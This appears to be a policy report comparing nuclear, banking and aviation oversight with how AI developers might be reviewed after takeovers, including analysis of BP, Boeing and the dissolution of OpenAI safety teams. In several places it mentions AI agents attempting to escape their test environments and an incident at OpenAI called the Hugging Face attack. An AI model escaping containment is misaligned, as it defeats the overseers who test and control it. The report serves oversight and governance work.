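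Slow reviews are also tolerable because nuclear plants can run for decades. Palisades could have run commercially for about 59 years before its licence ended, and a one-year review takes up less than 2% of that time. A frontier model may have successors within months. If Orrin had to wait a year, the model it agreed to buy might be out of date before the sale closed, and Tamarack's researchers might have left because of the uncertainty. An AI authority would probably need a deadline of weeks, so it would have to examine less or hire more people.

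Operator licences also depend on the long life of the equipment. Training someone for many months on one control room is worthwhile if the room will stay much the same for decades. An AI developer's staff would have to retake the examination with every new model, unless the licence covered the company's testing methods instead. An AI company also leaves no radioactive site behind, so it has no close counterpart to the dismantling fund, which takes up much of the financial review.

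The other features would work without a fixed site. Officials could examine a new parent company as well as a new licence holder, and could limit their consent to a stated purpose. The present holder could remain responsible until officials decided, as Entergy did while it ran Palisades for its last months. Officials could require a buyer to prove before closing that it had the staff it promised. Management of organisational change may be the easiest to adopt, because most of the work happens inside the company. Tamarack could review a small change in a few days, and the regulator would need to see only the few proposals that could seriously weaken the company's safety work.

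## Bank licences: separate approval of owners and managers

British bank regulators authorise the bank, approve anyone who wants to control it, and approve each of its most senior managers. A buyer approved as an owner must therefore still get approval for the chief executive or chief risk officer it wants to install. American nuclear regulators approve the company that runs a reactor and license the operators at its controls, but do not require separate approval for the managers in between.

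### Authorisation, owners and managers

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and insurers for financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. A bank's authorisation lets it carry on certain activities, such as taking deposits, as long as it keeps meeting minimum standards called threshold conditions. The authorisation is attached to the company, so it survives a sale of the bank's shares. A buyer that took over the deposits and loans without the shares would need its own authorisation.

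Part XII of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* requires anyone who decides to acquire control of a bank to notify the regulator in writing before buying. Control starts at 10% of the shares or votes in the bank or its parent, and the owner must notify the regulator again before reaching 20%, 30% or 50%. People who act in concert must add their holdings together, so two funds with 6% each may need approval if they agree to vote together.

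An investor with less than 10% of a bank's shares or votes also has control if they let it exercise significant influence over the bank's management. The PRA's *Prudential assessment of acquisitions and increases in control* (2024) lists signs of such influence, including a right to appoint a director, a veto over changes to the business plan, and the bank's use of intellectual property that the investor owns. A similar test would suit AI developers, since a company that supplies a developer's chips or models may also own a small stake in the developer. The test would not cover a licence-and-hire deal unless the buyer also held shares or votes in the developer.

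The regulator can object to a buyer only if the notice is incomplete or on grounds that the Act lists:

- the buyer's reputation
- the reputation, knowledge, skills and experience of anyone who will direct the bank as a result of the purchase
- the buyer's financial soundness
- the bank's ability to keep meeting its own financial and other requirements
- whether regulators could supervise the group that the bank would join
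- any reasonable suspicion of money laundering or terrorist financing

The regulator must also disregard the economic needs of the market, so a shortage of lenders is no reason to accept a careless buyer.

These grounds allow the PRA to examine what a buyer intends to do. The PRA recommends early talks with a buyer that plans a "transformative" change, meaning a material change to the bank's business plan, governance or financial position, usually within three years. The PRA may then ask for much the same documents as it would from a new bank. In the Palisades case, by contrast, the American nuclear commissioners held that an applicant's business motives were not material. The PRA can assess a buyer's plan without guessing at its motives. If the same approach applied to AI, Orrin's plan to double the pace of Tamarack's releases would count as transformative.

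The regulator has 60 working days to decide, starting on the day it acknowledges a complete notice, and can pause that period once. It can attach conditions, but generally only if it would otherwise object. If it doesn't respond by the deadline, the purchase counts as approved under the Act. This protects buyers from slow officials, but an understaffed AI authority with the same rule could approve a dangerous buyer by missing a deadline. If a buyer gives no notice, the regulator can object to its control afterwards under the Act's enforcement rules.

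Regulators approve a bank's senior managers as individuals. Before someone becomes chief executive, chair, finance chief or chief risk officer, the bank must check that the candidate is fit for the post and obtain the regulator's approval. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together.

Since April 2026 the same regime has also covered some owners. Under the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), a controller with significant influence over a bank's day-to-day management may need approval as a senior manager. A controller's representative may also need it, as may executives of a parent company, even if they work abroad. For banks, the PRA focuses on people who carry out the group's strategy inside the bank or could otherwise affect the bank's soundness, rather than on those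 who set strategy for the whole group. Under such a rule, an Orrin executive who decided when Tamarack released its models would need approval, but one who set sales targets for all of Orrin's subsidiaries might not.

### Going from 8% to 35% of a bank

Suppose Orrin owns 8% of Larch, a fictional British bank, and has no say in its management. Orrin wants to raise its stake to 35% and replace Larch's chief risk officer with one of its own executives.

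If Orrin buys the shares in one deal, it passes the 10%, 20% and 30% thresholds together and can cover them in one notice. If it buys in three stages, to 15%, 25% and 35%, it must notify the PRA before each. Once it holds 35%, it can raise its stake to just under 50% without another notice.

If the PRA receives a complete notice on Monday 1 March 2027, it must acknowledge the notice by 3 March. The 60 working days then end on 28 May, allowing for public holidays. The PRA must consult the FCA before it decides.

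Larch, not Orrin, applies for approval of the new chief risk officer. The PRA has three months to decide, but its median time was 28 days in the winter of 2025–26, down from 62 a year earlier. If Larch applies on 4 May, it might have an answer around 1 June and should have one by 4 August. The PRA may also review the candidate as part of its assessment of Orrin, because that assessment covers anyone who will direct the bank as a result of the purchase.

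| Event | Approval needed | Who applies | When | What continues meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch gets a new main shareholder | None for Larch's own authorisation | Nobody | Not applicable | Larch keeps serving customers |
| Orrin goes from 8% to 35% | Approval of Orrin as a controller | Orrin | Before it buys | Orrin keeps its 8% and the present managers run Larch |
| Larch replaces its chief risk officer | Approval of the new officer | Larch | Before the new officer starts | The present officer stays in post |
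| An Orrin executive begins to run part of Larch day to day | Approval of the executive as a senior manager | Larch | Before the executive takes on that role | Larch's own managers make the decisions |

The present chief risk officer might leave before her successor takes over. A bank can fill a senior post temporarily without approval, but only if the absence is temporary or reasonably unforeseen. Orrin's plan to replace her would not meet that condition. Her absence probably would if she resigned to join a competitor and Larch then sent her home for her notice period.

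If that happened on 1 June, her deputy could take over at once. Larch would have 12 weeks, until 24 August, to apply for approval of a permanent or interim successor, and the PRA would then have until 24 November to decide. Before April 2026, Larch would have needed the PRA's decision within the 12 weeks. The deputy could oversee the bank's risks for almost six months without approval, at a time when a new owner may be changing how the bank works. The deputy would have to follow the conduct rules for senior managers from the first day, and Larch would have to report any breach.

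### The origins of the managers regime

Regulators already approved individuals before the 2008 financial crisis, under the Approved Persons Regime. According to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, the people who examined the crisis found that regime inadequate. A parliamentary commission on banking standards proposed changes in *Changing Banking for Good*, and Parliament amended the law in 2013, as the FCA explained when it consulted on the new rules. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, describes it as a shift from collective responsibility towards the individual accountability that had been lacking after the crisis.

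The statements of responsibilities, written in advance, make it harder for managers to shift blame, a problem that approval alone cannot solve. Without them, if a board of ten approves a disastrous investment, each director can more easily say that the decision belonged to the board or to a colleague's department. A related rule, the Duty of Responsibility, lets a regulator act against a senior manager if the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

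The regime also sets basic conduct rules for almost all staff. Under its certification requirement, the bank itself checks every year that staff below the top level who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs.

### What the evaluations found

The PRA evaluated the regime in December 2020 and found that senior staff took more responsibility for their actions and that firms and the PRA could hold individuals to account more easily, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). About 95% of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the PRA surveyed 120 firms, fewer than a tenth of those it regulates. A bigger problem than the survey's size is that firms were giving their impressions of the PRA's rules to the PRA, their own supervisor.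 The survey also did not measure whether banks took fewer reckless risks.

Mondaq reported in 2026 that there had been no enforcement cases under the Duty of Responsibility and, at least in the public's perception, no noticeable rise in enforcement against individuals. Some managers may still have faced action, because regulators can also punish breaches of the conduct rules. Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020) adds that the PRA sees the regime mainly as a tool for supervision and acknowledges that cases take a long time, but ten years is long enough for a few to have finished. The lack of cases could mean that managers behave better because they know regulators can identify them, or that managers have little to fear, and the number of cases alone doesn't show which.

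The costs are easier to measure. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports that the FCA estimates firms' compliance costs at £434.5 million a year and expects its latest proposals to cut them by about 53%, or £230 million. Abolishing certification would account for £133 million of that saving.

The two regulators published those proposals on 22 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), some posts, including the head of internal audit and the chair of the risk committee, would no longer need prior approval, and firms would only have to notify the regulators of appointments. The chief executive, chair, finance chief and chief risk officer would still need prior approval. So would the chief of operations, because of the risks from AI and cyber incidents. The regulators could still require prior approval for the notification-only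 posts in exceptional cases, such as when they have serious concerns about a firm's governance.

The PRA expects applications for approval to fall by about 43%, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). The consultation closes on 22 January 2027. The regulators aim to publish final rules by 30 June, but Parliament must first pass a bill it has been considering since May 2026. The regulators recognise that a lighter burden may increase risk, according to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026).

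These reforms are probably better evidence than the 2020 survey of which parts of the regime regulators value. The government had set a target of halving the regime's burden, which gave regulators a strong reason to cut, but they kept prior approval for the most senior posts. They were more willing to give up the part that covers ordinary teams. Certified staff would no longer appear on the public register, so outsiders would lose one way to notice that most of a risk department had left for a competitor.

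### Responsibility after a reorganisation

The best argument for approving individuals is that somebody must still be responsible for each important task after a reorganisation. Suppose Orrin's managers close the committee that approves Larch's largest loans and merge Larch's fraud team with Orrin's. Both tasks appear in a senior manager's statement. Larch must keep the statements and the map up to date, so it has to record who is now responsible for large loans and fraud. If nobody is, the PRA can see the gap. Tamarack's safety framework, by contrast, does not have to name anybody.

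The PRA might not notice a gap quickly. Since April 2026 banks have had up to six months to send revised statements, and they need to send only the latest version. Under the October proposals they would send statements only on request. To follow a takeover closely, a regulator would have to ask for the map before the sale and again soon afterwards.

A manager's record also stays with them after they leave the job. When a senior manager applies for a similar post elsewhere, the PRA takes earlier approvals and experience into account, and the new employer must obtain references from former ones. If a manager resigned during a misconduct investigation, the old employer should consider mentioning it in the reference. If Orrin bought Larch and replaced all its senior managers, their records would still go with them to their next bank.

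### Delay, paperwork and blame

FCA figures published in April 2026 show that the PRA decided every recent application within three months and 98% within two months, which the government wants to make the new limit. A wait of four to eight weeks is tolerable if the present manager stays or a deputy can act, although firms complain that approval is slow. The wait would matter more to an AI developer that had lost its head of safety and wanted to release a model the following week, but an authority might well want to delay that release.

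Approval can also narrow the choice of candidates. According to DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, the 2020 evaluation found that a lack of diversity in recruitment was an unintended consequence of the regime. One firm warned the PRA in 2025 that giving credit for earlier approvals could create a "closed shop". The PRA replied that a brief reference to past experience would not discourage firms from promoting new people. AI developers may have more reason to worry than banks, because few people have led safety work on a frontier model and most of them learned it at a handful of companies.

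A stronger objection is that the regime encourages defensive paperwork. A manager who may have to show that she took reasonable steps has good reason to record every warning and ask for a legal opinion before every decision. Some of those records are useful because they show a new owner or an inspector why the bank rejected a loan, but others show only that a meeting took place. The regulators have partly conceded the point by proposing to end certification and the routine submission of statements. But the largest estimated saving is on yearly checks of many people, so the cost of the whole regime is a poor guide to the cost of approving five or six managers at one developer.

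Under a regime based on individuals, one person can also take the blame for a collective failure. Suppose Larch's board votes seven to two to cut the risk department's budget by 40%, against the chief risk officer's advice. A year later the department misses a fraud it would have caught before the cut. Under her statement, she was responsible for controlling the bank's risks, but the seven directors who voted for the cut made that much harder.

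She is judged in law on whether she took reasonable steps, not on whether the bank failed. If she objected in writing and told the board which checks would stop, she has a good defence. The chief executive and chair have their own statements and may have to explain their votes. Bvalco's *Note on collective and individual accountability* reports that the PRA considers the two kinds of accountability complementary if firms approach them correctly, and that the PRA makes the chair lead the board's work on culture. The same evaluation recommended seeking further views on whether the two reinforce each other, so the PRA did not regard the question as settled.

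A change of control makes blame harder to assign. When the PRA judges whether a manager took reasonable steps, it considers how long she had been in the post. That is fair to a chief risk officer who arrived with Orrin in June and faced a failure in July, but it also means that no one may be clearly to blame for failures in the first months after a takeover, because the old officer has left and the new one has hardly started. A written handover, in which the departing officer listed known problems and her successor signed the list, would make it clearer who was responsible.

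### Which posts at an AI developer would correspond

Some banking posts have obvious counterparts at Tamarack.

| Post at a British bank | Nearest counterpart for Tamarack | What the holder would answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Chief executive | Whether the safety team has the staff and authority it needs |
| Chief risk officer | Head of safety | Whether Tamarack follows its framework when it trains, tests and releases models |
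| Chief of operations | Head of security and computing | Protecting model weights and keeping AI agents contained during tests |
| Head of internal audit | A reviewer outside the safety team | Whether the safety team's own tests are sound |
| Chair of the risk committee | Chair of a board safety committee | Whether directors hear about serious warnings |
| Senior manager at the parent company | The Orrin executive who can overrule Tamarack on releases | The effect of Orrin's orders on safety |

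If lawmakers followed the British proposals of October 2026, Tamarack's chief executive, head of safety and head of security would need prior approval, while the reviewer and the committee chair would need only notification. The PRA would require prior approval for a post at a bank's parent company only if the equivalent post at the bank needs it. Other posts at the parent would need only notification. The Orrin executive might therefore need only notification, although this post may matter most in a takeover. Tamarack's head of safety could then keep her title and responsibilities while someone no official had examined made the decisions.

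The statements of responsibilities would have to cover internal work as well as releases. At OpenAI, for example, a statement would have recorded in advance who had to decide whether to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, though it could not have ensured a better decision.

Officials would find it harder to judge a head of AI safety than a chief risk officer. A bank regulator can compare a candidate with many earlier ones and ask about losses in past recessions. AI safety has no agreed qualification and a short record of failures to learn from. The British government's planned changes would help. Mondaq's *Reforming The Senior Managers & Certification Regime* says regulators could specify when they would approve a manager for a limited time or with conditions. An AI authority could approve Orrin's candidate for a year and decide again after seeing how she handled two or three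 releases.

Two AI measures partly resemble the separate approval of bank managers. The first printed version of New York's RAISE bill included an audit of senior compliance staff, and OpenAI's memorandum with California named a committee chair. Neither gave officials a say over who would hold the post next.

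## Safety culture after mergers at Boeing, BP and AI laboratories

Officials can approve a capable head of safety whose team still hides its mistakes. Even without replacing anyone at the top, a buyer can disturb the habits that lead staff to report faults and managers to act on the reports. BP and Boeing both went through large mergers in the late 1990s. After later fatal accidents, investigators found serious weaknesses in safety culture at both companies, and found that the culture varied from site to site.

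### How surveys measure safety culture

A survey captures only the part of a company's safety culture that researchers call safety climate, which is what staff believe at the time. For example, staff at an AI developer might rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agree that their manager would delay a release over a safety concern. Because the answers depend on the manager, researchers usually average them by team.

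They first check that the team's members agree with each other, because an average of 3 could mean that everyone is lukewarm or that half the team is delighted and half is afraid. A common index of agreement is

r_WG = 1 − s²/σ²

where s² is the observed variance, the average squared distance between the team's answers and their mean, and σ² is the variance if people answered at random. On a five-point scale with every answer equally likely, σ² is 2. Perfect agreement gives an index of 1 and random answers give about 0. Many researchers treat 0.7 as enough agreement to speak of a shared climate, though this is only a convention.

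Suppose a company has two safety teams of eight. In the first, four people answer 5 and four answer 4. In the second, four answer 3 and four answer 2. Every answer is half a point from its team's mean, so s² is 0.25 in both teams.

| Group | Average | s² | r_WG |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Second team | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Whole company | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.375 |

The company's average of 3.5 looks respectable but describes neither team. Members of the second team agree with each other as strongly as members of the first, but they agree that safety comes second. The low index for the whole company indicates that it has no single climate, but the index rises if the second team is small. With 36 people in the first team and four in the second, the company's average would be 4.3 and its index 0.695, almost at the conventional threshold. A buyer that saw only those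 two figures could easily miss the second team.

The index is also too high for most teams, because people rarely answer at random and tend to rate their employer fairly well. If that tendency alone would produce a variance of 0.9, instead of the 2 expected from random answers, the index for each team of eight would fall from 0.875 to 0.72.

Differences between teams seem to affect accidents. In a study published in 2000, the psychologist Dov Zohar surveyed 53 work groups in one manufacturing company. Members of the same group tended to agree about how seriously their supervisor took safety, but ratings differed between groups and predicted minor injuries over the following five months. In a later study of 36 plants, Zohar and Gil Luria found similar variation within companies, which they attributed to supervisors' discretion in carrying out formal procedures. A buyer could therefore keep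 every written procedure and still change how safely a team works by replacing its supervisor.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. Flammable liquid shot out of a stack open to the air and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. BP had acquired the refinery when it merged with the oil company Amoco around the start of 1999.

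Before the merger, Amoco had a central process safety group to prevent fires, explosions and chemical releases. It reported to a senior vice-president and issued detailed standards. BP dismantled this structure, handed most of the work to individual business units and left voluntary committees to share good practice. According to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the investigation report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the change saved money but weakened the process safety function, which no longer reported to senior refinery executives. BP also stopped updating Amoco's engineering specifications, although former Amoco refineries continued to use them.

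In another reorganisation in 2001, BP combined the refinery with four chemical plants, and its process safety staff joined a department that served several sites. BP undid the combination a few years later. The refinery had nine plant managers between 1997 and the investigation into the explosion. Weeks before the explosion, consultants told the refinery's leaders that they had never seen leadership change so often in so short a time.

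BP's policy required managers to check that organisational changes would not make operations less safe, and the refinery's rules required a formal review of changes in staffing and organisation. For the larger changes, managers mostly held discussions instead of formal reviews. The CSB concluded that the explosion would have been less likely if BP had reviewed the safety implications of its changes to staff, policy and organisation.

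The merger was only partly to blame, however. A study for BP in 2002 linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of reduced maintenance spending, and Amoco had owned the refinery for more than half of that decade. Some safety recommendations still open in 2001 dated from 1993. BP's refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland, which had not come from Amoco, had a large fire and two other serious incidents in 2000. British investigators found that decentralised management there had produced "strong differences in systems style and culture". This suggests that BP's own way of managing did at least as much harm as the upheaval of the merger.

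At the CSB's urging, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, known as the Baker panel after its chairman, the former US Secretary of State James Baker. The panel conducted interviews, visited refineries, ran a survey and reviewed documents (Rodriguez, 2011). It found that BP's five US refineries had separate process safety cultures, all with significant weaknesses. It described a very positive and open environment at Cherry Point in Washington state and a generally positive one at Carson in California. It found that BP had not built trust between managers and workers at Texas City, Whiting and Toledo.

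The Texas City and Whiting refineries came from Amoco, and Cherry Point and Carson came from ARCO, which BP bought in 2000. BP decentralised safety at both companies after acquiring them, yet trust was not equally poor at every refinery. Local habits from before the mergers probably mattered. An approval that treated BP as one organisation would have hidden the differences between refineries, as the company average does in the example of the two teams.

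BP also relied on the wrong measure of safety. Its managers were reassured by improving injury rates, which mostly reflect accidents such as slips and falls, while the refinery's risk of a major explosion grew. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it took comfort in how rarely its chatbot insults users while its agents were escaping from their test environments more often.

BP's process safety audits in 2001 and 2004 each lasted a week and focused on management systems instead of checking what operators did. The refinery's computer records showed that the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups in the five years before the explosion. Operators did not report this, and managers did not check the records for it. By early 2005 the refinery's own business plan listed the fear of reporting incidents among its main safety risks.

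### The merger review that OSHA has not required

In March 2007 the CSB recommended that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, require companies to carry out a management-of-change review of organisational changes that could affect process safety. The recommendation covers mergers, acquisitions and reorganisations, changes in staffing levels or experience, and policy changes such as budget cuts. If a similar rule applied to AI developers, Orrin would have to review its purchase of Tamarack, any dismissals from the safety team and any cut in the team's budget.

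OSHA replied that its existing standard already covers these changes where they affect chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities, and offered to explain this to its regional offices in a memorandum. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) records that the board rated this response unacceptable. A memorandum is easier to withdraw than a rule, and the board feared that an employer could defeat OSHA's interpretation on appeal by arguing that the standard had not given fair warning.

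In December 2013 OSHA asked for public comment on revising the standard, and in 2022 it held a stakeholder meeting, but it had still not proposed new text, according to the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor. OSHA moved the project to its list of long-term actions in September 2025, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025). The project was still on that list in the agenda covered by J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda*. The recommendation to revise the standard was the only one of the CSB's 26 Texas City recommendations still open in March 2025, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*.

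BP already had such a rule of its own and ignored it. A legal duty would have helped only if inspectors enforced it, and before the explosion OSHA had carried out just one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998. Inspectors also cannot easily enforce an unclear duty. Britain's licence condition 36 for nuclear sites avoids that problem by expressly naming organisational change.

*Management of Safety and Health During Organizational Change*, a tool kit published by the Chemical Manufacturers Association in 1998, gives companies facing a reorganisation guidance on the review. Contra Costa County, a refining area in California, was still distributing it in 2024. But a 2002 survey found that only 44% of chemical processing companies covered organisational change in their reviews.

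### What the 2024 panel found at Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then required an expert review of manufacturers that certify part of their own work. Under an organisation designation authorisation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected employees of a manufacturer approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing has more than 1,000 such employees. The authorisation belongs to the company, but its value depends on whether these employees can tell their managers that an aircraft doesn't comply.

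The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, analysed seven surveys by the company and its unions, and conducted over 250 interviews. The Boeing interviewees came from six locations and ranged from line workers to a board member. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded.

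The panel made 27 findings, including a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Many employees could not explain the company's safety culture programme. Boeing preferred staff to report concerns through an online system called Speak Up, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and usually went to their managers instead. Those managers did not always enter the concerns in the safety system. A manager could also be investigating a complaint from within their own chain of command while deciding the complainant's pay.

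Understanding of safety culture varied among Boeing's sites, and the panel recommended that the company measure the variation. Delegated staff outside Renton and Everett, Boeing's two main factories in Washington state, felt less supported. Boeing had restructured the management of delegated staff to protect their independence, but for some engineers the reporting line had changed only "on paper", and they still reported to their old supervisors. The written procedures also still described the old structure. An official who compared organisation charts from before and after the restructuring would have concluded that it was complete.

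Executive pay was another indication of Boeing's priorities, with product safety accounting for about 4% of the annual incentive award for 2022. Boeing had also made safety training a condition of long-term awards and created a board committee on safety. The panel credited several of these measures, but when it asked for evidence that the changes protecting delegated staff had worked, Boeing produced no metrics.

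The panel's evidence is also limited. It used mainly qualitative methods and did not publish scores by team, so outsiders cannot calculate how much staff agreed or how much the sites differed. It recommended regular surveys and outside assessments. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

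### Whether the McDonnell Douglas merger caused the decline

Critics often date Boeing's decline to August 1997, when it completed its merger with McDonnell Douglas, a rival aircraft maker. In their account, although Boeing was the buyer, managers from McDonnell Douglas took control and put cost ahead of engineering. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president and later its chief executive. He told the *Chicago Tribune* in 2004 that he had meant to change Boeing's culture so that it would run like a business rather than an engineering firm.

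His remark is good evidence that a leader from the acquired company wanted to change the buyer's culture, but weaker evidence that he succeeded or that the change made aircraft less safe. The first MAX crash came more than 20 years after the merger, and much else happened in between.

Some of Boeing's troubles began too early for the merger to explain them. In October 1997, about two months after the deal closed, Boeing had to halt its 737 and 747 assembly lines because a production increase it had planned before the merger was too fast for its factories and suppliers. Other pressures came much later. Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 in response to a more efficient Airbus aircraft, under a chief executive who had never worked at McDonnell Douglas. The FAA panel also found that experienced staff had left or retired during the pandemic.

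The panel's account of human factors, the study of how pilots and other people interact with aircraft, is the closest thing to a test of the merger's effect. Boeing's specialists worked closely together in the Seattle area on the 757 and 767, and the panel called their work from that time the gold standard. Their influence later declined because of reorganisation, decentralisation, downsizing and the relocation of the company's headquarters. The panel did not name the merger as a cause, but Boeing moved its headquarters in 2001 under leadership produced by the merger, so these explanations are not fully independent of it.

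The panel could not determine whether the 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas weakened Boeing's safety culture, because it examined the company's safety management only from 2009 onwards. A better test would compare answers to the same survey before and after the merger. If managers from McDonnell Douglas caused the decline, scores should have fallen first in the teams they took over, and fallen less at comparable manufacturers that had not merged. No such comparison appears to exist. The merger probably contributed to the decline through the leaders it brought in, but the evidence doesn't show that Boeing would have avoided its later failures if it had not merged.

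The possibility that the acquired company's managers changed the buyer is itself important to a regulator. A review of Orrin's purchase of Tamarack would normally look for harm to Tamarack's safety team. If Tamarack's chief executive then took over research at Orrin, the review would also have to cover Orrin's existing teams.

### Production approvals after Boeing bought Spirit

Boeing sold its Wichita factory in 2005, and the business became Spirit AeroSystems, which made fuselages for the 737. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had opened it to repair faulty rivets from Spirit, and the bolts that should have held it in place were missing. Boeing had no record of removing the panel. The failure involved work that passed between the two companies, which is one reason to reunite them.

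Boeing completed its purchase of Spirit on 8 December 2025, for $4.7 billion according to Aviation News Online's *Boeing completes acquisition of Spirit AeroSystems*. Boeing (2025) presented the deal as a commitment to safety and quality. The company is integrating Spirit's commercial operations in Wichita, Dallas, Tulsa and Prestwick, while part of the Belfast business becomes an independent subsidiary, according to CAPA's *Boeing completes acquisition of Spirit AeroSystems* (2025).

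Boeing did not need a new production certificate for the 737 when it bought Spirit, because it already held one and was responsible for the parts its suppliers made. US rules let a company transfer a type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, but not a production certificate, which is tied to the manufacturer. Any approval that Spirit held in its own name would lapse if the company holding it ceased to exist, unless the FAA issued a replacement.

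Boeing must tell the FAA about changes to its factories or quality system that may affect its aircraft, and it needs approval before it moves a factory. New inspection procedures at the Wichita factory could count as such a change, but a new owner alone does not.

After the panel blew out, the FAA capped 737 production at 38 a month, then raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some aircraft, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. After a takeover, an AI authority could similarly let the new owner approve minor model updates while officials examine a sample of them.

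### Google DeepMind and OpenAI's safety teams

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge. Google said combining their staff and computing resources would speed up progress and help it build more capable systems more safely. The two groups already had the same owner, but they had different histories, and their researchers now had to agree on when a model was ready.

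A year later Google also moved its Responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to the people who build the models. This could help safety staff find problems early, but it could also make it harder for them to object to a release, because they would now report to the managers responsible for it. Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, so formal safety work continued after the merger, but the framework does not show which of the merged labs' habits prevailed.

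OpenAI broke up its safety teams without any merger. In July 2023 it created the Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research, and Altman acknowledged that the company had more to do.

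In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI, and moved its members to other groups. In February 2026 it did the same with the small Mission Alignment team and described the change as routine reorganisation.

OpenAI's account is plausible, because engineers may listen more to a colleague on their own team than to a separate department. But BP also spread its process safety work across the business after it disbanded Amoco's central group, and the people who remained had little influence. Both outcomes look the same on an organisation chart, so to tell them apart, an outsider or OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee would need to know who took over each of the old team's tasks, how much time and computing power those people had, and whether their objections still changed any decisions.

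Outsiders have little data of this kind. No one appears to have published a team-by-team survey of safety culture at a frontier developer in 2025 or 2026. The Future of Life Institute's index grades each company overall and in several domains, but not by team, so it can hide differences between teams just as a company average can. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack makes allegations about OpenAI's culture, but no court has tested them yet. Departing employees such as Leike give useful testimony, although people who leave may be more critical than those who stay.

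### Forty safety staff in three teams

Suppose Orrin buys Hazel, an invented developer with 40 safety staff in three teams. The evaluation team of 18, which tests models before release, scores 4.2 out of 5 on a climate survey. The containment team of 14, which keeps AI agents inside their test environments, scores 3.9. The incident team of eight, which investigates failures and can stop a test, scores 4.6. Orrin keeps the first two teams and closes the third.

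Orrin can truthfully say that it has kept 80% of the safety staff, and the average score falls only slightly, from 4.18 to 4.07. But nobody could tell from either figure that Hazel has lost the only people who investigate incidents.

A reviewer could find the gap before the sale from a list of who will take over each task, like the one a British nuclear operator would draw up. If Orrin says the containment team will take over investigations, the reviewer can test this by giving three members of that team the raw records of five past incidents, without the incident team's conclusions, and asking them to find the causes. The plan is credible if they find four of the five, but if they find only one, Orrin should keep some of the incident team until others have learned the work.

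The reviewer can't yet observe how staff will behave under Orrin's managers, because those managers haven't started. Even sincere promises may be broken the first time keeping them would cause an expensive delay.

| Question | Before the sale | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Who does each safety task? | The list of tasks and Orrin's named successors | Whether those people are doing the work or only appear on the chart |
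| Can they do it? | Results on past incidents | The quality of their investigations of new ones |
| Do staff report problems? | The share of logged incidents that staff reported to Hazel's managers | The same share under Orrin's managers |
| Do managers listen? | Releases that Hazel delayed, and who will have that power | Whether Orrin has accepted a costly delay |
| Do staff trust managers? | Scores and agreement for each team | The same questions, with answers from people who have left |

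The number of reports is a poor measure by itself, because a fall could mean either that the models are safer or that staff are afraid to report. The reviewer should compare reports with automatic records, as managers at Texas City could have done with the level gauge. Suppose Hazel's computers logged 50 attempts by agents to leave their test environment in the year before the sale, and staff reported 40 of them. In the year after the sale, the computers again log 50 attempts but staff report 15, so the share reported falls from 80% to 30% even though the number of logged attempts hasn't changed.

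Survey scores can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose ten of the 14 people in the containment team average 4.5 and the other four average 2.4, which gives the team its score of 3.9. If the four resign after the sale and Orrin doesn't replace them, the score rises to 4.5 even though nobody has changed their mind. An official who compared only the two averages would mistake this for an improvement. The reviewer therefore needs to track each person's answers over time, through an outside survey firm that keeps their names from the company, and to interview the people who leave.

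The reviewer would have to survey the incident team's eight members and collect their records before the sale closed. After Orrin disbands the team, they may leave for other companies, and they may have signed agreements that limit what they can say. Most of the comparisons would still have to wait a year.

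## Proposed federal licences for frontier AI

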